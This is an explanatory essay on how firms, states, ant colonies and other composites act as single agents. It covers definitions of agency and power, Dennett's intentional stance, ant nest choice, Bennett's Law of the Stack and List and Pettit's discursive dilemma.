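# How firms, states and other groups act as single agents

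## What makes something an agent

A composite agent is an agent made of separable parts, such as people, offices or programs. Firms and states are familiar examples. Newspapers report that a company wants to enter a market or that a government fears an invasion, and economists and historians reason in the same way, mostly without asking whether the company or government literally wants or fears anything. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) adds churches, political parties, trade unions and social clubs to the list. All of these groups have members, meaning parts that are themselves agents, and the members disagree, know different things and often pursue their own interests. For this reason, people have long disputed whether talk of a group's aims is shorthand for talk about its members. Group-agent realism is the view that some groups are agents in their own right.

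The dispute is partly about what an agent is. By one workable definition, an agent is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by treating it as pursuing goals with the means it has.

### Values, goals and power

Values are the lasting standards by which an agent ranks outcomes. A goal is a particular outcome the agent is trying to bring about. Power is the capacity to achieve many possible goals.

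A bicycle firm's standing concern for profit is a value, since the firm prefers a surplus to a loss whatever it is doing that year. Its plan to open a second plant in a port town is a goal. The goal serves the value, but the firm can give up the goal and still value profit. If the price of steel doubles, for example, the directors drop the plant and look for another way to make money. The firm's cash, credit and forty engineers give it power, and they would help it buy out a rival nearly as well as they would help it build the plant.

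This is a working definition, and no definition of agency is generally accepted. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, decline to look for a canonical one, because people have introduced the concept for different purposes. Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose theory of group agency is probably the best known, also name three conditions. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they require an agent to have beliefs, to have desires or preferences, and to be able to process both so as to act on them. Their "desires" cover both values and goals, but the triple of values, goals and power leaves out beliefs.

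Without values, the bicycle firm could go on building for as long as its plan worked, but once the port town refused a permit, it would have no basis for choosing one fallback over another. Pettit describes a robot in roughly this position, built only to stand fallen cups and bottles upright on a table, and he counts it as a simple agent. So a system can perhaps be an agent without values distinct from its goal, but only until its project ends. A firm that has money in the bank and a concern for profit, but no project, does nothing for now. It is still an agent if a good opportunity would lead it to act, but if no opportunity ever would, it has no behaviour to predict.

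An agent may have very little power at a given moment. A bedridden planner might rank outcomes and work out in detail how to win an election, yet be unable to move or speak. Most people would call her an agent who lacks means. A definition based on behaviour has trouble covering her, because she produces none. The natural fix is to include what she would do if she had the means. Given a telephone she could use, she would start the campaign, whereas a telephone would make no difference to a chair.

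A thermostat has a goal, its set temperature, and power over one boiler, but it has no value distinct from that goal that could lead it to prefer another temperature. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) grants it half a dozen beliefs for the sake of argument, then points out how little content they have. The same device, wired to a different sensor and switch, would regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. A chess program meets all the conditions for agency, though only within chess. It has a lasting ranking of outcomes (win, draw, loss), goals that change from move to move (trap the bishop, shelter the king) and power in the form of its legal moves. Anyone who finds this definition too generous probably wants it to require action across a wider range of situations, or something more than behaviour.

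### Beliefs and planning

Pettit argues that purposes alone are not enough to make something an agent. A sunflower reliably keeps itself turned towards the sun, but it would be implausible to call it an agent, because it does not pursue its end across circumstances that vary more than the angle of the sun does. The table robot has to adjust to the size, shape, distance and direction of each bottle, and it can do so only if something in it registers these and steers its movements accordingly. Beliefs in this thin sense do seem necessary for agency. The behavioural definition tacitly includes them, since nothing can pursue a goal through changing conditions without keeping track of those conditions.

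Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make a related distinction between goals, desires and habits. A desire may have no effect on behaviour, and a habit may persist after it has stopped making sense. To tell a goal from a habit, experimenters let a rat learn the way to water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat stops going to the old place with little further training, they take that as evidence of a goal. One can run the same test on an organisation. If an office keeps compiling a monthly report after its last reader has retired, it is acting out of habit.

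On Chai and Railton's account, planning adds to a system's agency but isn't required for it. They list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning and autonomy. Each comes in degrees, so an agent has a profile of capacities rather than a single rank. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef, and they see little reason to deny that it has some agency. They say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room.

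Some philosophers would drop the requirement that an agent represent its goals, too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a theory of minimal agency by Barandiaran and colleagues in which a bacterium is an agent because it regulates its exchanges with its surroundings to stay in existence, without representing that goal. But the theory also requires an agent to maintain itself through metabolism. A firm meets that requirement only if "metabolism" is stretched a long way, so a definition that includes bacteria can still exclude groups.

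### Expected utility

The standard model of goals and beliefs working together is expected utility. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for what the agent prefers. Beliefs enter as probabilities. The expected utility of an act *a* is the sum, over every state *s* the world might be in, of the probability of the state times the utility of doing *a* in it:

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*)

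The agent takes the act with the highest sum. Suppose that the new bicycle plant earns 50 million if demand is strong and loses 20 million if it is weak, that not building yields nothing, and that the firm's utility is money. If the firm puts the chance of strong demand at 0.6, building is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 20 = 22 million, so it builds. If it puts the chance at 0.25, building is worth 0.25 × 50 − 0.75 × 20 = −2.5 million, so it does not build. The firm's values are the same in both cases, so an observer who sees only the decision cannot infer those values without assuming something about the firm's beliefs.

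The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that this model fits an agent whose preferences among gambles meet four axioms. The preferences must cover every pair of gambles, must not be circular, must not change abruptly when probabilities change slightly, and must stay the same when both gambles are mixed with the same third one. Some utility function then represents them, and any other that does so can be obtained from it by multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant. Abel and Ho conclude that a single utility of, say, 4.3 has meaning only through the preference ordering that the whole function represents.

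The axioms require coherence, meaning consistency among an agent's judgments, goals and actions, at one time and over time. A firm's preferences are incoherent if it prefers the port to an inland site, the inland site to the capital, and the capital to the port. It will pay a small fee for each switch and, after three switches, return to its original site with three fees spent.

The utility-maximising model is far too permissive as a test of agency. Any sequence of movements maximises a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else, so even a chair counts as a perfect maximiser. The model distinguishes agents from other things only if the observer chooses a fairly simple utility function beforehand and then checks whether the behaviour maximises it.

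It is also too narrow in one popular form. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards, usually write a goal as a number for each step, which the system adds up over time. Abel and Ho review a 2021 theorem by Abel and others showing that some ways of sorting policies (rules for what to do in each state) into acceptable and unacceptable cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the latest state. Suppose a firm orders brakes for plant A and then for plant B, from supplier X or Y, and its owners will accept either supplier as long as both plants use the same one. The total reward for buying X at both plants plus the total for buying Y at both equals the sum for the two mixed policies, because both sums contain the same four rewards. The two acceptable policies therefore cannot both score above the two unacceptable ones. A reward that also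 depended on the previous order would solve the problem.

### Measuring power

Power can also be measured numerically, as the best result an agent could achieve for each possible goal, averaged over the goals. Suppose a firm might have any one of four equally likely goals, and that reaching its goal scores 1 and missing it scores 0. With its money in the bank, the firm could reach any one of three of these goals, so its power is 0.75. With the money already spent on a half-built plant, it could reach only one, so its power is 0.25. The measure uses the best achievable result because it concerns what the agent could do, and a lazy or foolish agent may do much less.

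Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into a formal definition. They work with Markov decision processes, models that consist of states, actions and the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next. A reward function *R*, which gives a number to each state, stands for a goal. V\*(*s*) is the highest total reward obtainable from state *s*, with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Power is then an average, written E, over a distribution of reward functions:

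POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot control. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random draw between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state that lets the agent choose between two states to settle in has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

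These figures depend on which goals are averaged. If the only goal is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the most power of any state. Turner and colleagues address this by using symmetry to prove that if one state offers a copy of all the options at another, plus some more, it has at least as much power under most distributions of goals. They also prove that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. That result applies to agents that act optimally, which firms do not, but it fits the observation that organisations with very different aims all like to hold cash.

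In an older sense, used in politics, power is the ability to get other people to do what they would otherwise not have done. This differs from the ability to bring about outcomes in general. A hermit with good land and tools can reach many goals but commands nobody, while a prison guard may command fifty people and be able to change almost nothing else. In a composite agent, one kind of power depends partly on the other. The bicycle firm can build in the port town only if its directors can get engineers to move there, so the firm's ability to bring about outcomes depends partly on the power some members have over others. A formal measure that treats the firm as one decision-maker with a fixed set of actions assumes that whatever the firm orders will happen.

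### Prediction or inner states

Philosophers disagree about what makes it true that a system has goals. Dennett thinks it depends on whether we can predict the system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its maker intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and want given its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. For example, a player can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if it would soon lose a rook as a result, without knowing how the machine works. For Dennett, a system is a believer in the fullest sense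 if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour from the intentional stance.

He denies that this makes agency subjective, because although observers are free to choose whether to take up the stance, how well it works is a matter of fact. Suppose Martians could predict every movement on Wall Street from the motion of particles. They would foresee the exact finger movements of a broker ordering 500 shares, but they would miss a real pattern unless they also saw that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

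One objection to the intentional stance is that it works on everything. A lectern, for example, behaves as if it wants to stay where it is. Dennett replies that the stance adds no predictive power here, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds what he calls the unity condition, which requires that talk of wants unify cases that no single mechanism explains. An animal meets it because it seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. A thermostat fails it because the same mechanism closes its switch every time.

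On Dennett's account, a firm is an agent if treating it as one predicts what it does, whatever its members think they are doing. Large firms do well by this standard. A price cut, a lawsuit and a round of dismissals have no mechanism in common, but a concern for profit connects them. The case is doubtful when a simpler prediction is available. If one owner decides everything, an observer can predict the owner and ignore the firm. Treating the firm as an agent is useful when its conduct persists while people come and go, and Pettit accordingly requires a group agent to revise its attitudes in ways that are robust to changes of personnel. An observer must also decide which desires to attribute to the group. For human beings, Dennett starts from a familiar list of basic desires, such as survival, food and comfort. A company's charter may supply something comparable, but it is much less clear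 what the list would contain for a ministry.

The rival accounts require real internal states. On the standard theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Donald Davidson, something is an intentional action if the right mental states, such as a desire and a fitting belief, cause it in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope and intends to loosen his grip, but the intention so unnerves him that his hand slips. His intention caused the result he wanted, but not in the right way, so he did not drop the man intentionally. Michael Bratman, like many later philosophers, holds that intentions cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs. He sees them as commitments that guide later reasoning and hold a plan together over time. He adds that a person's standing policies about which desires to act on can count as that person's own standpoint,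 because they help to make him the same agent from one year to the next.

Whether a group can have intentions of its own depends on what one counts as an intention. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have the relevant attitudes, which suggests that a firm's intentions are really those of the people who speak for it. If only causal role matters, a firm's intentions can be found in its resolutions, budgets and by-laws. A written rule never to borrow more than half of the firm's worth guides a company much as Bratman's policies guide a person. Davidson's example of a climber who is so unnerved by his wish to drop his partner that he loosens his grip also has a corporate counterpart. The directors resolve to close an old plant, a clerk leaks the resolution, the workers walk out in anger, and the plant closes. The decision caused the closure, but the firm did not carry out the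 decision. An observer who had predicted only that the plant would close would have missed this difference, so examining a firm's internal processes seems to have a real advantage.

Members' intentions to act together are not enough to make a group an agent. Pettit describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. Each intends to act with the others, but there is no fact about what the group as such would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. The strangers had only one plan, whereas a company has procedures for making plans in new situations.

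### Fragmentation

Fragmentation is the division of a composite agent's information, interests and authority among its parts. In the bicycle firm, the sales director has the best estimate of demand, the board judges plans by profit, and the finance director controls the money. Suppose the sales director believes the chance of strong demand is 0.25 but reports 0.6 because her bonus depends on the new plant. Everyone acts rationally given their own aims and information, but the board calculates an expected profit of 22 from the false figure and builds the plant. With her honest figure, it would have calculated −2.5 and refused.

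Whether the firm acted as a coherent agent depends on what it believed. If it believed 0.6, the figure it acted on, it was a coherent agent deceived by one of its members. If it believed 0.25, because someone inside the firm knew that figure, it acted against its own values. Anyone who looks for inner states has to decide which office's states belong to the firm. Dennett can say that there may be no fact about what the firm believed, as he does of people who deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs. People are divided too, so division alone doesn't rule out agency, but a member of a firm can earn a bonus for misinforming the others, and no part of a person can.

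The problem can remain even when a group's members are honest. Abel and Ho describe a rat with a large piece of cheese ahead and a small piece on either side. The best route for one goal collects the large piece and the left one, and the best route for another collects the large piece and the right one. If the rat averages the two routes, it walks straight ahead and misses both small pieces. Similarly, a firm that averages two departments' excellent plans can lose the benefits particular to each.

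Pettit's theory also raises a puzzle about how a group agent could begin. It holds that individuals become a group agent when they undertake to reason at the level of the group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds this hard to understand, because the undertaking seems to require an agent, and the group agent does not exist yet. Possibly the founders commit themselves separately, each signing the articles of association on his or her own behalf, so that the first step requires no agents other than the founders.

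## How parts that are not agents can form one

Townsend's puzzle about how a group agent could begin is hard because starting one seems to require an existing agent. The puzzle would be easier if agents could form from parts that are not agents, and sometimes they clearly do. For example, a delivery drone flies around a crane and lands at the right door. An observer can predict its behavior well by treating it as trying to reach an address, although its camera, map and rotors are not trying to do anything.

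### Four parts of an agent

One way to analyse the drone is to list the jobs its parts must do. It needs goals, situational awareness (a grasp of the facts relevant to those goals), planning capacity and implementation capacity.

The part that holds the goals (a term used loosely here to include values) evaluates descriptions of possible outcomes. In the drone, this part may be just the address on an order, which makes any landing place right or wrong. It could also be a program trained to approve certain outcomes, much as one part of a system scores results in actor-critic learning while another chooses actions. A written goal can be flexible, since it can include instructions on when to check with whoever wrote it.

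Situational awareness turns observations and stored facts into a description of the situation. Much of this work is leaving out irrelevant detail. The drone's camera records the colour of every roof, but a planner needs only its position, the wind, the battery charge and the obstacles.

Planning capacity takes this description and a goal, and produces a description of an action that would serve the goal reasonably well. Implementation capacity turns the description of the action into a change in the world. The drone's rotors do this, and so do a company's machines, staff and money. Money is the most flexible of these, but it works only through trades with others, so it is often unclear whether a hired courier is part of the agent or part of its surroundings.

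If *o* stands for the observations, *g* for the goal, and S, P and I for awareness, planning and implementation, the whole agent is a chain of functions:

outcome = I(P(*g*, S(*o*)))

Each part's output has to reach the next part in a form that part can use. Developers who build agents out of language models use code for this, which they call scaffolding. It gives a model its written goal and passes the model's answers to other software. In an office, the scaffolding consists of forms, meetings and reporting lines. The same four parts would not be an agent without scaffolding.

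The formula oversimplifies, because a good planner sometimes plans to gather information. A drone that cannot tell whether a roof is flat flies lower to find out, so its observations depend on its earlier plans, and its goal determines which facts are useful. Parts designed separately will therefore probably work less well together than parts that developed together.

People often get parts of agency, such as goals, awareness and planning, from one another. A coach supplies planning, but the client has to describe the situation. A doctor who runs tests and prescribes pills supplies both awareness and planning, so the patient only has to want to get well and take the pills at home. The executor of a will supplies everything except the goal, which came from the person who died.

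### A company's charter and its board

In law, a company is a person distinct from its directors and shareholders. On its own, it has no awareness and cannot plan. But it has a goal, which on a common view is to maximise value for the shareholders. It also has some capacity to carry out that goal, because it can do things in law that no director can do in his or her own name, such as own the company's plant or employ its chief executive.

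The board makes up for this. Its members have a fiduciary duty, which legally requires them to act for the company's benefit and not their own, so as directors they must plan towards the company's goal. Suppose the chief executive of the bicycle firm retires. Employees tell the board what the business lacks, and a headhunting firm sends a list of candidates. The board considers what each candidate would probably do for the shareholders and votes for one. The company then appoints her under a contract that binds the company and not the directors. If every director left the following year, their replacements would take on the same goal.

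Many real charters permit any lawful business and leave the company's purpose to company law, and lawyers disagree about whether that purpose is shareholder value alone. The directors are also people with aims of their own, so the company's planning part, unlike the drone's, is made up of agents. But the company's goal doesn't have to be anyone's personal wish. A director who doesn't care about the shareholders can still work out what would be good for them, just as a lawyer can for a client she dislikes.

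### Minds made of simple parts

Naming a part "planning capacity" does not explain how it plans. If something clever inside the drone does the planning, the same question arises about how that thing plans, and so on without end. Philosophers call such an inner thinker a homunculus, or little man. The same problem affects any theory of vision in which someone inside the head watches a picture.

Dennett argued in *Brainstorms* (1978) that explaining a mind by a little man inside it leads to a regress only if the little man has all the talents he was brought in to explain. A theorist can instead replace him with a committee whose members are each more ignorant and narrow-minded than he was, then replace each member with a committee of even less capable ones. Each step removes some ability, so the series ends with members that only have to answer yes or no when asked, which a switch can do.

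Route-finding shows how such a series can end. A standard program gives the depot a distance of zero. It then repeatedly takes the nearest junction it has not yet dealt with and adds the length of each road leading out of it to that junction's distance. If the sum is smaller than the distance recorded for the junction at the other end, the program replaces the old figure. It finds the shortest route from the depot to every junction on the map only by adding and comparing numbers, and a circuit of switches can do both.

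Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a whole psychology of this kind in *The Society of Mind* (1986). His best-known example is a child building a tower of blocks. A part called Builder switches on parts that begin the tower, add blocks and determine when to stop. The part that adds blocks switches on others that find a block, grasp it and put it in place. Builder appears from outside to know how to build towers, but it consists only of parts switching other parts on and off. Minsky called all of these parts "agents", which is misleading because most of them pursue no goals.

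This ends the regress, but it doesn't show that any particular mind works this way. Someone would still have to find the parts and show that they are simple enough. A bolder claim is that the parts of a mind are agents in the full sense. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit looks for a mathematical theory of agents composed of agents, which he thinks would apply to a person's inner conflicts as well as to corporations and states. He suggests that some people run something like an internal dictatorship that suppresses many of their motives, while he himself tries to get his different desires to trust the whole.

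A commenter on Kulveit's post objected that a collection of agents is a very poor model of a human mind. The commenter wrote that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and that describing a mind this way is possible but achieves little. In the commenter's view, a mind has separate components with different abilities and tendencies, but they are not much like agents.

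Kulveit could reply with his test for a collective agent, Dennett's intentional stance, which can also be applied to the parts of a person. A smoker's craving may pass the test, because if he throws away his cigarettes he finds himself offering to walk the dog past the tobacconist, and if the shop is shut he remembers a friend who smokes. The patch of brain that detects edges in what he sees fails the test because it lacks this versatility. So the objection is probably right about most components of a mind and wrong about a few. The objection doesn't undermine Minsky's theory, which needs parts that are not agents.

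### Ants choosing a nest

The best experimental evidence on how parts can form an agent comes from *Temnothorax*, a genus of small ants that live in crevices and move to a new nest when something destroys the old one. Biologists have compared the choices of whole colonies with those of single ants, testing for a mistake that people and other animals often make.

Suppose a tenant is choosing between a cheap flat far from work and an expensive flat nearby. A letting agent then shows her a third flat, which is as far away as the cheap one and costs more, though still less than the nearby one. This third flat is a decoy because it is plainly worse than the cheap flat but not plainly worse than the nearby one. It gives her no reason to change her mind about the other two, yet decoys like this often make the option they resemble more popular. If 50 tenants in 100 take the cheap flat without the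 decoy and 60 take it with the decoy, their choices violate a condition called regularity, under which adding an option never increases the share of people who choose an existing one.

Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, tested whether colonies make the mistake of letting a decoy change their preference between two other options. They gave 26 colonies a choice between a dark nest with a large entrance and a bright nest with a small one. These ants like darkness and small entrances, so each nest had one advantage. A decoy for the dark nest would be equally dark but have an even larger entrance, making it clearly worse. The decoys had no detectable effect on the colonies' preferences. The researchers had expected the ants to behave irrationally, according to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than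 Brainy Individuals*.

With 26 colonies, a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Nor did the result show whether living in a colony mattered, since perhaps no *Temnothorax* ant is susceptible to decoys. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, settled the second question by giving the same difficult choice to isolated ants and to intact colonies. The isolated ants switched their preference between the two nests depending on which unattractive decoy they had met, while the colonies' preferences stayed the same with or without a decoy. This is more surprising than the familiar finding that groups cancel out their members' random errors, because the isolated ants' error was systematic and averaging would have preserved it.

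The proposed explanation is that most ants in a colony never compare nests. A minority of the ants scout the area. When a scout finds a site, she inspects it, and the better it is, the more likely she is to start leading nestmates there, one at a time. Some of those nestmates start recruiting too. Once enough ants have gathered at one site, the colony moves there, according to ASU News' *Ants compete, recruit to identify best colony*.

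Suppose four scouts find each of two sites, and the number of ants grows by 50 per cent an hour at the better site and by 30 per cent at the other. After four hours, the better site has 4 × 1.5⁴ ≈ 20 ants and the other has 4 × 1.3⁴ ≈ 11. If the colony moves once a site has 20 ants, it chooses the better one, even if no ant has seen both. Adding a third, unattractive site doesn't change any ant's opinion of the site she has visited. But a lone ant has to visit the sites herself and ends up comparing them, so the third site can affect her opinion of the other two.

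*How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* points out that individual ants can compare options, but a model in which they never do so reproduces the colonies' choices. In this model, an ant accepts a nest site and recruits other ants to it if the site's quality exceeds a fixed threshold, and otherwise keeps searching. Researchers at the University of Bristol noted that such a rule also avoids circular preferences, which often arise when an animal compares options in pairs and uses different standards each time.

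Ants that judge nests by a simple threshold can collectively choose the better of two acceptable nests if their thresholds differ. Imagine 100 ants with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. About 70 of them will accept a nest of quality 0.7 and about 60 a nest of quality 0.6, so a majority decision picks the better one. If every ant had a threshold of 0.5, all 100 would accept both. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, found that colonies of another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*, preferred the better of two options and that their workers' thresholds varied. The paper proposed the mechanism with brains in mind, because a neuron can only fire or not fire. The mechanism also closely resembles Dennett's last committee, whose members can only answer yes or no.

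Colonies also suffer less than lone ants from choice overload, in which decisions get worse as options multiply (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018, *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*). When experimenters replaced one good and one poor nest with four of each, lone ants became much worse at choosing a good one, while colonies did as well as before. If two nests are nearly equal, little depends on the choice and a rational chooser should decide quickly, but people and lone ants take longer over it. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* found that colonies of the rock ant avoid this mistake.

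However, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, found that single ants did better than colonies when the difference between the options was easy to perceive. If recruitment feeds on itself too strongly, a colony can also settle on a site just because it took an early lead by chance. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, showed that the strength of feedback most likely to pick the best option depends on how many options there are. A group tuned to choose between two sites may therefore change its preference when a third appears, and look irrational. The ant experiments show that colonies resisted the decoys in these tests, but not that they would resist every change in the options.

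A lone ant can find and choose a nest, so she is a modest kind of agent, and a colony is made at least partly of agents. But in the colony she only has to judge one site and recruit other ants to it, which is much less than she can do. The colony can therefore prefer one nest to another even if no ant in it does.

### Planners with aims of their own

When an agent gets its plans from a separate part, that part's other goals can affect what the agent does. Suppose a driver wants the fastest way home, which takes 40 minutes, and her navigation app earns a fee for every car it sends past a certain restaurant. The app offers her three routes, of 45, 50 and 60 minutes, all of which pass the restaurant. She picks the 45-minute route because it is the fastest of the three, but the app selected those three to earn its fee, and she cannot detect this unless she knows the roads.

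A planner can work out how to reach a goal without wanting to reach it. A householder can work out how a burglar would get into her house without wanting to rob it, and then lock the cellar window. A planner can also be biased without having a hidden aim. A friend who would never suggest breaking the law leaves out some plans, but he isn't steering anyone towards an end of his own. It may still be hard in practice to build a powerful general planner without also giving it something like goals, and the builder could add some on purpose. In a company, the planners are people, who have goals of their own.

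### What gets lost between the parts

A composite can also fail when every part is honest and competent, because an accurate summary may leave out what the planner needs. Suppose the bicycle firm's sales office expects a foreign chain to order either 2,000 bicycles or none, with equal probability, and reports an expected order of 1,000. Each bicycle costs 300 to make and sells for 500, and the firm cannot sell the leftovers. The planners take the report at face value, make 1,000 bicycles and expect a profit of 200,000. But they are equally likely to make that profit or to lose the full cost of 300,000, so they lose 50,000 on average and would have done better to wait for the order.

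The sales office could have sent both figures, but it would have had to know that the planners needed them. More detail also takes longer to send and read. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner cannot obtain much of the relevant knowledge in an economy because it is scattered among the population. Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, uses this argument as one reason to let the lower parts of a system adapt for themselves.

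### Lower layers that cannot adapt

Bennett also proves a theorem about this, which he calls the Law of the Stack. He models a system as a stack of layers. Each layer works through the one below it, as a program works through a chip or an organ through its cells. Each layer has a vocabulary, a finite set of conditions it can express. A statement is a set of these conditions that can all hold at once. A policy, π, is a statement that restricts what the layer does. Its completions, Ext(π), are all the statements that contain it, including π itself. Bennett calls their number, |Ext(π)|, the policy's weakness. A weak policy leaves many further commitments open, and he uses weakness to measure adaptability.

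A task consists of a set of inputs and a set O of correct outputs, and a policy is correct if it allows exactly those outputs for those inputs. The utility of a task, ε, is the weakness of the weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs. The theorem assumes that each layer has a correct policy for its task. It also assumes that the upper layer gets its whole vocabulary from below, with each condition in it corresponding to at least one completion of the lower layer's policy. Then, if π is the lower layer's policy and ε and O belong to the upper layer's task,

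ε + |O| ≤ 2^|Ext(π)|

The proof is by counting. The left-hand side is the number of completions of the weakest correct policy in the upper layer. It cannot exceed the number of statements in that layer. A vocabulary of *n* conditions yields at most 2ⁿ statements, one for each subset, and *n* is at most |Ext(π)| because every condition comes from a completion in the layer below.

Suppose a warehouse's rules let it commit to morning deliveries, to evening deliveries or to neither, but not to both. Its policy has three completions, so head office, as the layer above, has at most three conditions to work with, and ε + |O| is at most 2³ = 8. If a new rule fixes deliveries in the morning, only one completion remains and the limit falls to 2. Head office can then no longer plan to serve evening customers, however skilled its planners are.

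The theorem sets only an upper limit on adaptability, so loosening the lower layer allows more adaptability above it but does not guarantee any. The limit also grows so fast that it soon stops mattering, and with 100 completions it is already 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Bennett uses the theorem to argue that current AI systems adapt inefficiently because their lower layers, such as the chip's instruction set, stay fixed. But a fixed layer may still allow many possibilities, and then the theorem hardly constrains what runs on top of it. The constraint is tightest when the lower layer is both fixed and narrow, like a warehouse with one permitted delivery time and no authority to change it.

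Tight control can also break a composite apart. According to Bennett, a collective has a common policy only if at least one policy is feasible for all its parts. For example, three workshops might need to use the same size of bolt. The frame shop can use 5 or 6 millimetres, and the wheel and brake shops can each use 6 or 8, so 6 works for all three. If head office then forbids the wheel shop to use 6, no size works for all of them. The wheel and brake shops can still share 8, or the frame and brake shops can share 6, but either way one workshop is left out. Bennett calls a group of parts that can still share a policy a splinter. Bennett also compares the breakdown to cancer, though only as an analogy, because cancer cells stop serving the body and pursue their own ends.

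## How a group reaches consistent judgments

The three workshops lost their common policy because head office forbade the only size of bolt that suited them all. A group can also lose its coherence through voting, without any such order. Voting is a form of aggregation, a procedure that turns the members' judgments or preferences into those of the group. The group's judgments may contradict one another even if each member's judgments are consistent.

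### Three judges and a contract

Legal scholars first noticed this in courts with several judges. Imagine that Judges Adler, Brook and Chen are hearing a claim for breach of contract. Under the law, they must hold the defendant liable if there was a valid contract and he breached it, and otherwise not. They hold these views:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | yes | yes | yes |
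| Brook | yes | no | no |
| Chen | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly. Brook, for instance, thinks there was a contract but no breach, so he finds no liability. But if the court decides every question by majority, it finds a contract, a breach and no liability, and no judge could accept all three without misapplying the law. Adler and Brook form the majority that finds a contract, Adler and Chen form the majority that finds a breach, and only Adler finds both.

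Kornhauser and Sager (2004) point out that a court can vote on each issue and derive the verdict from the results, or vote on the verdict directly. Here the defendant is liable under the first method but not under the second. Legal scholars call this conflict the doctrinal paradox. Pettit calls it the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that reasons its way to a decision, whether or not legal doctrine prescribes the steps.

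The pattern need not be rare. If each judge independently had an equal chance of holding any of the four possible combinations of views about contract and breach, it would arise in 6 cases out of 64, or about 9 per cent. Real judges hear the same evidence, so the actual rate could be quite different.

*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) gives a starker example. The employees of a worker-owned company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees doubts a different one of these points. Each point therefore has a majority of two to one, yet all three vote against giving up the pay rise.

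### The impossibility theorem

Replacing majority voting with another voting rule does not solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can meet four reasonable-looking conditions at once. Their result applies to any group of two or more members that has to judge two separate propositions, such as "there was a contract" and "there was a breach", along with the claims that both are true and that they are not both true.

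Universal domain requires the procedure to work for whatever views the members bring, as long as each member's own views are rational. Anonymity requires that the result not depend on who holds which view, so if Adler and Chen swapped opinions, the court would decide as before. Systematicity requires that the group's judgment on a proposition depend only on which members accept it, and that the same pattern of support lead to the same result for every proposition.

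The remaining condition is that the group's own judgments be rational. For every proposition, the group must accept either the proposition or its negation (completeness), but never both (consistency). It must also accept whatever follows from the propositions it has accepted (deductive closure).

The court's case shows why these conditions conflict. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the court accepts a proposition depends only on how many members support it. Three propositions have exactly two supporters each: that there was a contract, that there was a breach, and that there were not both. The court must therefore accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that there were both a contract and a breach, since it has not accepted the negation. But this implies that there was a contract,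 which the court has not accepted.

The argument extends to any larger odd number of judges. One can add judges in pairs, where one accepts both the contract and the breach and the other rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so their support stays equal. With an even number of judges, half can accept that there were both a contract and a breach while the other half deny it. The claim and its negation then have equal support, so the court must accept both or neither.

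The theorem rules out a two-thirds rule, a unanimity rule and even a rule that the minority wins. A companion paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2004), compares the theorem with older results about combining preferences.

### The ways out and their prices

Every solution gives up at least one of the conditions. Most discussion has focused on giving up systematicity, since there are obvious reasons to treat some propositions differently from others. The court could vote only on the premises, contract and breach, and derive the verdict from the results. It would then hold the defendant liable although two of its three judges think he is not. Using the same procedure, the worker-owned company would buy the guard although every employee opposes the purchase.

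Voting on premises also requires agreement about which propositions are the premises. A judge who finds it obvious that the defendant owes nothing may reason backwards and conclude that the contract was invalid. List and Pettit see no independent way to tell premises from conclusions. They add that the premises must be logically independent of one another, or the dilemma can arise among the premises themselves.

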